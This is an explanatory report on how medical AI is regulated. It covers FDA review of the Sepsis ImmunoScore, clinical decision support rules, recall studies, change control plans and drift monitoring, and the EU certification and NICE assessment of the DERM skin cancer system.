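### What the FDA authorized for the ImmunoScore

The ImmunoScore works more like a laboratory test than an alarm. The FDA's order (2024) limits it to emergency and hospital patients whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture to check for it. The software estimates whether the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians must not base that judgment on the software alone.

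Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, lists further limits. The software gives a single result when a clinician orders it, and clinicians should not use it for continuous monitoring or to follow a patient's response to treatment. Prenosis did not test it on children or validate it for intensive care or maternity units. Its score runs from 0 to 100 but is not the percentage chance that a patient has sepsis.

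The model is a fixed set of 1,000 decision trees with 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests. Twelve inputs are mandatory, and the software estimates any of the other ten that are missing. If a mandatory input is still missing after three and a half hours, the clinician gets no result. Two of the mandatory inputs are procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, blood markers of infection and inflammation. The study hospitals did not routinely measure them, so a laboratory measured them in frozen blood samples. A hospital that adopts the software may therefore have to order extra tests.

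Bhargava and colleagues, several of whom worked for Prenosis, built the model on 2,366 patients. They then tested it on 698 patients from three hospitals that had contributed nothing to its development. Physicians reviewed the full hospital charts to decide who had sepsis. The software sorted the patients into four risk bands:

| Risk band | Score | Patients | Had or developed sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
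| Low | 0–12.2 | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 87.2–100 | 33 | 23 (70%) |

The AUC was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86). The FDA's summary, which lists 746 patients for this test, gives a lower bound of 0.76, just above the goal of 0.75. The study also showed, as required, that the risk of sepsis rose from each band to the next.

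The software was better at recognizing sepsis than at predicting it. Its AUC was 0.84 for patients who already had sepsis at the first evaluation and 0.76 for the 52 who developed it later. In consultation with the FDA, the researchers combined both groups in the main result because the treatment is similar. They also left out about 7% of potentially eligible patients, who lacked the necessary measurements and were more often in intensive care or already in the hospital. Like the Epic study, this one did not test whether the score changed treatment or improved survival.

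The FDA placed the ImmunoScore in class II and wrote special controls for all later software of the same type. Developers must test on representative patients whose data was not used in training, justify their reference standard and performance goals, and report results by site and demographic group. They must also test what happens when inputs are missing or slightly wrong, and whether clinicians interpret the output correctly. After release, they must monitor the software's performance.

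### Why the two results don't show which model is better

The ImmunoScore appears to produce far fewer false alarms than Epic's second version. If the high and very high bands count as positive, it flagged 309 patients, of whom 124 had sepsis, or 2.5 flagged patients per true case, compared with four to eight for Epic's model.

In the ImmunoScore test, 22% of patients had sepsis, because doctors already suspected an infection in every patient tested. In the Epic study, 3.3% did. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity (82%) and specificity (66%), the ImmunoScore's positive predictive value would be about 8%, or 13 flagged patients per true case. This calculation is unfair to the ImmunoScore, since many patients in a general hospital population obviously have no infection and would be easy to rule out. Comparing its AUC of 0.81 with Epic's 0.82 to 0.92 would also be unfair, because it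 is harder to rank patients who all look infected than to distinguish them from patients with no sign of infection.

The models also differ in their inputs, the number of scores per patient and the reference standard. Even a fair comparison of accuracy could not isolate the effect of FDA review, because companies that expect good results may be more willing to apply.

The FDA's review did change how Prenosis validated the ImmunoScore. The company had planned a single validation group that included patients from the hospitals where it had built the model. The FDA directed it to separate those patients from patients at new hospitals. The ImmunoScore therefore had an external validation before it went on sale, while the Michigan results for Epic's model appeared three years after the model's release.

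### The line between decision support and a medical device

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed it from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA sets out in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
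2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It allows that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA published two drafts of its interpretation before issuing final guidance in September 2022. The final guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains. It also treated software that gives a risk score for a condition as a device and listed sepsis prediction tools among its examples, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

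The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. The revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), illustrates the limit with a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA would not regulate the program if it predicts a patient's future risk in general, but would if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

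The revision did not exempt sepsis alerts. The FDA's examples of devices still include software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician, and Epic's model appears to fit that description. The FDA moved the question of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The guidance is not legally binding, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

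### Arguments for and against the exemption

Some lawyers think the FDA has gone further than the law allows. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) argued that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. Moving the urgency test to the fourth criterion answers part of this objection, since that criterion concerns a clinician's ability to review the software's reasoning. But Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that clinicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The firm also criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute.

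Another argument for the exemption is speed, because a hospital with a faulty model would not want to wait a year for the improved one. The FDA took nearly 11 months to decide on the ImmunoScore. It took almost 14 months, from March 2025 to April 2026, to clear a second sepsis product, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. These periods may include time the companies spent answering questions.

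The case for local tuning is stronger. In the Epic study, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share, so a single national threshold would have worked badly somewhere. Bhargava and colleagues note that the ImmunoScore's authorization does not allow hospitals to calibrate it locally, and suggest that local calibration could improve its performance. But tuning means that each hospital runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients, and warn that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without doing so.

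Continuous sepsis alerts can also get through FDA review. The FDA (2026) cleared the second product, Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, on April 30, 2026, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. The device monitors adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so it is much closer to Epic's model. Its 115 inputs include medications and consultation orders, so testers still have to check whether it is detecting sepsis or a doctor's response to it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a study of more than 764,000 patient encounters in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Doctors who respond quickly to an alert may also give better care in other ways. Bhargava and colleagues report that reviewers have also raised concerns about the control group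 and false alarms.

The history of Epic's first model is the main argument against relying on hospitals and clinicians alone. A doctor can judge a single alert, but discovering that a model misses two-thirds of cases requires data on thousands of patients. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that outsiders can easily test. Four years later, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

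## US medical AI after authorization: updates, recalls and monitoring

The makers of IDx-DR and the Sepsis ImmunoScore had to produce new clinical studies because each product was the first of its type. Most AI devices instead reach the US market through the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. The public record often contains much less evidence about these devices. Companies also keep changing their devices after authorization, and some faults appear only once hospitals start using them.

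### The devices and the evidence behind them

The FDA's public list of authorized AI-enabled devices has 1,614 entries as of its September 2026 update, which covers decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorized 42 of these devices before 2016 and 335 in 2025. In a separate count, IntuitionLabs reports that 1,553 of the entries (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

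About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. According to the paper, radiology probably dominates because hospitals digitized their images early, researchers had large labeled datasets, and scanner makers could add AI to their existing machines.

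The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is incomplete. According to its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. It can therefore miss a product whose summary doesn't use them. A new version with its own authorization gets a separate entry. The list also excludes software that never went through the FDA, such as Epic's first sepsis model.

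IntuitionLabs also describes a review of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only six of the devices' public summaries cited a randomized trial, and three reported outcomes for patients. Almost half did not state the study design, and only 24% gave a sensitivity. Some of these gaps are harmless, since sensitivity is not the natural measure for a program that sharpens a scan or outlines an organ. The FDA notes that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so its reviewers may have seen figures that are not public. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device would have to get those figures from the company.

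### What the recall studies found

In a recall, a company removes a device from use or corrects it where it is. For software, the correction may be a patch or a warning to users.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorized devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. Manufacturers gave these main causes:

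| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

These recalls involved devices that contain AI, but the AI did not necessarily cause them. The FDA's list includes whole scanners with one AI function. In the review of 691 devices, one recall concerned an ultrasound probe whose handle could crack, and another concerned grease that left marks on head scans. Even a "diagnostic error" can come from ordinary software, for example if it brings up another patient's images.

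Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may come from the age of the devices, because one cleared in 2023 had not had time for a late recall. They also estimated, with a method that allows for shorter follow-up, that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Many problems therefore appear early, which suggests they are faults that testing missed rather than the result of drift. However, drift could also be rare in recall data because nobody detects it.

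Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch faster. Their products may also be in more hospitals, where more users can find faults. The analysis adjusted for specialty and for whether clearance came before or after 2020, but not for the number of units in use.

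A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices authorized up to August 2024, of which companies recalled 43 (4.8%) after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The two studies also cover largely the same devices. A link between limited evidence and recalls is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

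### Why updating a model is a regulatory problem

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A significant change generally requires a new submission. That works reasonably well for a pump that a company redesigns every few years, but AI developers may want to retrain a model whenever they have better data.

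Retraining can change thousands or millions of parameters at once. The new version might raise fewer false alarms on one brand of scanner and miss more disease on another, so the old test results don't automatically apply to it. But if every retraining needs a new 510(k), patients may have to wait for a better version. In the second quarter of 2026, the median traditional 510(k) for an AI device took 170.5 days, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

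In 2022 Congress authorized the predetermined change control plan, which lists changes a company intends to make to a device. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can later make those changes without another submission. The FDA's current recommendations for AI are in its August 2025 final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the plan's three parts.

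The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, such as better accuracy or support for another camera. It also states how often the device may be updated, whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they go to every customer or differ by hospital. A plan can therefore allow the kind of local tuning that Epic's customers do, which the ImmunoScore's authorization does not allow. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

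The modification protocol describes how the company will make and test each change. It covers the training and test data, the parts of the model that may change, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve before release. The company must also check that performance does not get worse in areas it wasn't trying to change. The protocol also describes how the company will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and return to the old version if necessary.

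The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against particular groups of patients. It must also cover their combined effect, since several small updates could together produce a rather different device.

The plan is binding once the FDA authorizes it. A company that departs from it may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal. Most changes to the plan require a new submission, so a company can't loosen its acceptance criteria after a disappointing test. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before the plan's changes. This prevents a chain of comparisons with versions that the FDA never reviewed directly.

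Few devices have such plans so far. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 (10.2%) had one.

### A retrained X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The current version has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%. Under the software's change control plan, the company can retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The impact assessment identifies a risk that the new version will do worse on images from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

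The protocol requires a test on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show a collapsed lung, including 120 taken with portable machines. The engineers retrain the model and get these results:

| Measure | Acceptance limit | Retrained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower end of 95% confidence interval at least 87% | 368 of 400 = 92.0% (89.3% to 94.7%) | Pass |
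| Specificity | Lower end of 95% confidence interval at least 88% | 1,456 of 1,600 = 91.0% (89.6% to 92.4%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, portable machines | At most 5 percentage points below the current version | 98 of 120 = 81.7%, compared with 106 of 120 = 88.3% | Fail |

The new model is better overall but misses eight more cases among the portable images. The drop of 6.7 points exceeds the limit, so the company can't release this version under the plan.

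The engineers add more portable images to the training data and retrain the model again. This time they test it on fresh X-rays, because a team that keeps retesting on the same images may eventually pass by luck. The new version meets all three limits. The company can release it without asking the FDA, as long as it documents the tests, tells users what has changed and does the monitoring it promised.

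If the engineers discover that the same model can also find lung nodules, which may be cancer, with a sensitivity of 95%, the company still can't offer this feature under the plan. Looking for possible cancer is a new use, with different patients, a different reference standard and different consequences when the software is wrong, so it needs a new submission.

The FDA's own examples show similar limits. According to Brown and Szewczyk, a plan can extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification, but it can't add heat imaging or turn a tool for clinicians into one for patients.

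### Detecting drift when diagnoses come late or never

A company has to notice that a model has a problem before it can use a change control plan to fix it. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on real-world performance notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks. These tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

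Monitoring the software's sensitivity and specificity after authorization requires true diagnoses, which can be hard to get. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a letter in which the FDA argued that, in breast screening, a radiologist often can't tell whether the software's positive result is correct without a biopsy. Negative results are even harder to check because most people with a clear scan get no further tests, so a missed cancer may not be found for months or years.

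Input monitoring can begin immediately because it needs no diagnoses. The company or hospital compares recent inputs with the ones used in testing. For images, it might track the scanner model, brightness, patients' ages and the share of images the software rejects. The company or hospital can also track the outputs. If the software used to flag 12% of patients and flags 20% after a hospital buys a new scanner, they should investigate. Images from the new scanner may be causing errors, or the hospital may be seeing sicker patients. Input monitoring can miss some problems. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the correct answers may change even though the images look the same.

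Experts can find some of the missing answers by reviewing a random sample of cases, ideally without seeing the software's output. The sample has to include negative results, but missed cases can be very rare among them. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. It clears about 8,840 people, including 20 who are ill. A random sample of 500 cleared patients would contain about one missed case. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the sample would contain about two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

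Sampling works better when the disease is common. With the accuracy observed in the IDx-DR trial and a prevalence of 19%, a sample of 500 negative results would contain about 16 missed cases, or about 28 if sensitivity fell by ten percentage points. For rarer diseases, reviewers can concentrate on patients whose scores were just below the threshold, where errors are more likely. They then have to correct for this selection when they estimate the overall error rate.

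Tracking performance by subgroup can reveal problems that an average hides. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% at a clinic with a tenth of the patients, the figure for all clinics falls only to 87%. But figures for small groups are unstable, and checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a company should expect about one per check. The company can also compare how often different groups get no result, which doesn't require knowing the patients' diagnoses.

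### Why adverse event reports catch few AI errors

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The review of 691 devices found 489 such reports, which concerned only 36 of the devices. They described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

The reports do contain useful warnings. Companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports, compared with 26 of the other 655. A report and a recall may come from the same fault, so this doesn't show that the reports gave much advance notice.

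The low numbers are weak evidence that the other devices work well, because people can only report errors they notice. A nurse can see a blank screen or a broken probe, but when software misses a tumor, it returns the same negative result that a healthy patient would get. By the time another doctor finds the tumor, few people may remember that software was used, and a radiologist who agreed with the result may regard the miss as their own mistake.

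Investigators also can't tell from individual reports how often a model is wrong, just as they couldn't from individual alerts for Epic's first sepsis model. They would need to know how many patients the software assessed and how many had the disease, which the reports don't include. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for analyzing adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, according to AuntMinnie. The platform may make existing reports easier to study, but unreported errors will still be missing.

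### The dispute over the 510(k) route

Lee and colleagues argue that the 510(k) process may miss early failures of AI devices. They propose requiring studies that follow new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the company provides confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the FDA doesn't require them.

The recall data support requiring some validation more clearly than requiring prospective studies. Recalled devices with no reported validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective studies.

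Some defenders of the current system say the FDA already has enough power and flexibility, according to the Congressional Research Service. They can also point out that about 95% of AI devices have had no recall. Others in the industry think the 510(k) route demands too much. In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai sought a partial exemption for several types of software that detect or diagnose disease in images or put urgent cases first. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports Harrison.ai's argument that companies often offer fewer functions in the United States because the process is burdensome. If so, some patients miss out on useful software, and recall databases don't record this.

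The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice device changes that affected safety. The FDA made its point about biopsies in reply to that claim when it rejected the request on April 1, 2026. The agency also disputed the idea that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product. According to Carey, the FDA examined all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for such software. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had an authorized product of this kind.

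This is the best evidence for the 510(k) route because it shows that reviewers found problems before patients were exposed to them. But it covers only one type of software and doesn't show whether the tests that companies eventually passed were demanding enough.

The petition would have allowed manufacturers to rely on their own plans for monitoring devices after release. The FDA objected that it would have no way to evaluate those plans, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026) lists the limits of such monitoring among the agency's reasons for refusing. The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans instead.

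### Monitoring rules still in preparation

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices covers both the evidence for authorization and monitoring after release. The final version, which will contain only recommendations, is on the agency's lower-priority "B-list" in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In April 2026 the agency was still considering comments on the draft, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

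The request for comment on real-world performance closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance falls. It said the request was for discussion only and proposed no policy. In August 2026 it asked about monitoring again, this time for generative devices.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress required the FDA to report, within 90 days of its 2026 budget passing, on any changes to the law it would need to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment.

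## Skin cancer assessment in Europe: third-party certification and audit

In the European Union, third-party organizations called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices; there is no central agency like the FDA that authorizes them. In 2025, the British company Skin Analytics announced that its AI system DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) had received a certificate in Class III, the highest risk class in EU device law. DERM examines photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. According to Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, the certificate allows DERM to clear patients without a doctor checking its decision.

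Skin Analytics' news page, *Regulatory Certification*, dates the announcement to February 6, 2025. The announcement does not name the notified body or list the lesions that DERM can't assess.

### What DERM assesses

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the UK's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. According to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), DERM is for adults with suspected skin cancer. In the service that NICE assessed, a family doctor first refers the patient urgently, and a trained staff member then photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscope, a magnifying attachment for examining skin.

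DERM is a frozen model that sorts each lesion into one of seven categories: three types of cancer (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), two pre-cancers, atypical moles and benign lesions. If a lesion has features of several categories, DERM chooses the most serious. Patients with a benign result leave the urgent pathway and receive advice on what to watch for. If DERM suspects cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do next.

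DERM cannot assess lesions on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes (such as the inside of the mouth), or lesions hidden by hair. In NHS services that used it, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. The exclusions affect people from Black and Asian ethnic groups more because they are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles.

In June 2026 Skin Analytics introduced DERM Zero, a Class III version for a standard smartphone, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026). The studies below tested the original system.

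### From risk class to certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on its output. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An undetected melanoma can kill the patient, so a program that sends people home without a doctor's review fits Class III.

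The classes do not correspond to the American ones and differ even between the EU and the UK. DERM entered the UK market in Class I and later moved to Class IIa, according to pharmaphorum's *Smartphone-based skin cancer diagnostic certified for use in UK*.

After classification, the company needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing the product, controlling changes, managing risks, choosing suppliers and handling complaints. The company also prepares a technical file on the device, which states the intended use and contains the design, the risk analysis and the results of verification and validation.

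The clinical evaluation in the file brings together the evidence from patients. The company must show that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For Class III devices, the regulation normally requires clinical investigations, with some exceptions.

The notified body then audits the quality system at the company's premises and reviews the technical file. For many devices in the middle risk classes, it reviews only a sample of the files, but it must assess the file of every Class III device. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years, sometimes with conditions. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, next to the notified body's four-digit number.

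The notified body must audit the company at least once every 12 months and make at least one unannounced visit every five years. The maker of a Class III device must update its safety report every year and get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

### What an auditor asks to see

An auditor can't judge a neural network by reading its parameters. Instead, the auditor typically chooses a claim or an event and follows it through the company's records. Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM with another while two hospitals were using it, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary on a study of those hospitals. For a change like this, an auditor could ask to see:

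- the reason for the change and the names of the people who approved it
- the sources of the new training images, and proof that no patient appears in both the training and test data
- the acceptance criteria, with evidence that the company set them before the test
- results for each type of cancer, skin tone and camera
- the updated risk analysis and instructions for users
- complaints and missed cancers since the release

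A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement of the law, of a standard the company follows or of the company's own procedures. Skin Analytics set sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and pre-cancers, according to the researchers' *Response* to the commentary. If a quarterly report showed a sensitivity of 93% for squamous cell carcinoma, that would not necessarily be a nonconformity, because the shortfall might be due to chance in a small sample. But if the company's procedure required it to investigate the shortfall and it didn't, the auditor would have a clear nonconformity to report.

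Auditors usually grade findings as minor or major. For a minor one, such as a missing signature on a test report, the company must fix the problem and its cause by a deadline. A major one, such as releasing a retrained model without testing it, can lead the notified body to refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### How many cancers DERM misses

The DERM-003 study compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person, and the DERM-005 study compared it with teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess images remotely. A hypothetical service that assesses 10,000 lesions illustrates what the results would mean in practice. About 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, so roughly 600 of the lesions would be cancerous and 9,400 would not.

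| Study and assessor | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Missed cancers per 10,000 lesions | Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 lesions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DERM-003, DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 24 (12–44) | 45.0% | 5,170 |
| DERM-003, dermatologists in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 37 (22–60) | 77.4% | 2,124 |
| DERM-005, DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 36 (11–92) | 73.3% | 2,510 |
| DERM-005, teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 18 (3–68) | 71.9% | 2,641 |

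DERM missed fewer cancers than the dermatologists in one study and more in the other. The percentages in DERM-005 correspond to 63 and 65 of 67 cancers, a difference of two. In DERM-003 the reference standard was also weak, because it relied on a single dermatologist's opinion for lesions without a biopsy.

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than the dermatologists, since the confidence intervals overlapped. But neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a real difference. The two studies therefore don't establish that AI "can match or exceed specialist doctors" in critical clinical assessments. Skin Analytics' chief executive, Neil Daly, described the certificate as the first time regulators had determined this in Europe.

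Larger datasets come from everyday use. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics. Among the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM detected 95% to 100% of melanomas, depending on the version. Attrition bias arises when cases without an outcome drop out of the analysis. In their reply to the commentary, the researchers accepted that criticism of this bias was partly correct but argued that it didn't substantially undermine the results.

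Company data from April 2020 to November 2023 covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed in hospital services with a recent version of DERM and had the final outcomes needed to calculate sensitivity. Among these, DERM found 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The 97% sensitivity means 18 missed cancers per 10,000 lesions. A 2026 poster written entirely by Skin Analytics employees, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, gives sensitivities of 94.6% to 98.1% for different types of lesion.

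The company's announcement gives a different figure, 99.8% accuracy in "ruling out cancer". This appears to be the negative predictive value, the chance that a lesion DERM clears is free of cancer. Like the positive predictive value, it depends heavily on how common the disease is. A program that cleared every lesion in the example would score 94%.

### How many patients avoid a dermatologist

An independent group that reviewed the evidence for NICE estimated that using DERM autonomously could roughly halve referrals of eligible lesions to dermatologists. If a quarter of lesions are ineligible, that would spare dermatologists about 38% of all lesions.

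The estimate is uncertain because DERM's specificity varied widely. With the results from DERM-005, the program would clear about 6,900 of 10,000 eligible lesions. The company's own economic model assumed a specificity of 42%, based on real-world data, and at that rate the program would clear about 4,000. Some patients with cleared lesions would still need a routine appointment for a non-cancerous skin condition.

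Hospitals can also have a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM clears. NICE cites an estimate that this second reading would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would reduce missed cancers from 30 to 12 per 10,000 lesions. However, at the two hospitals that Thomas and colleagues studied, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the decisions to discharge. If second readers overturned the same share of 6,900 discharge decisions, about 2,800 to 3,500 more patients would stay on the urgent pathway, or roughly 150 to 190 for each additional cancer found.

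The second reading also lets the company discover missed cancers. Once DERM discharges patients on its own, a missed melanoma may be found only when the patient returns, perhaps to a different hospital. The measured sensitivity could then rise just because the company learns of fewer misses.

### What NICE decided

A CE mark allows a company to sell a device but doesn't oblige a health service to use it. In August 2024, before the Class III announcement, NICE published draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), that called for more research before the NHS used DERM. But the final guidance of May 1, 2025 allows NHS teledermatology services to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence.

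NICE asked for evidence on four points:

- DERM's accuracy within a teledermatology service compared with teledermatology alone, particularly for people with black or brown skin
- the number of lesions it identifies as benign and the share of these that move to non-urgent care
- the number of referrals that lead to face-to-face appointments
- the proportion of lesions that DERM can assess

During this period, a health professional must also review the results of patients with black or brown skin. DERM-003 included no people with black skin, and 1% of participants in DERM-005 had black skin. The company reported no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the data too limited. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so collecting enough cases will be slow.

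NICE also requires regular monitoring of DERM's performance. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), Skin Analytics is responsible for this, and hospitals don't have to do any monitoring unless they agree to it with the company. Skin Analytics therefore supplies much of the evidence NICE will use to judge DERM. NICE updated the evidence plan in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

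### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. DERM meets this definition. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training and test data, keep logs, give users clear information, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The system can still make autonomous decisions, but its maker would have to explain how anyone could notice a fault and stop the system when no doctor checks individual results.

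Device law already covers some of this, and companies complained about having to meet two sets of rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. In December it also proposed a revision of device law that would have moved medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the law for each sector.

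EU lawmakers accepted a delay but left medical devices in Section A. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved only machinery to Section B. The high-risk duties now apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so companies do not need a separate certification procedure. Under the Act, it can also get full access to the training and test data where relevant, run its own tests if the company's are inadequate, and examine the trained model if other ways of checking have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying again.

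Existing notified bodies can do this work if the authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements, including AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where equivalent rules in device law allow it to limit AI Act duties.

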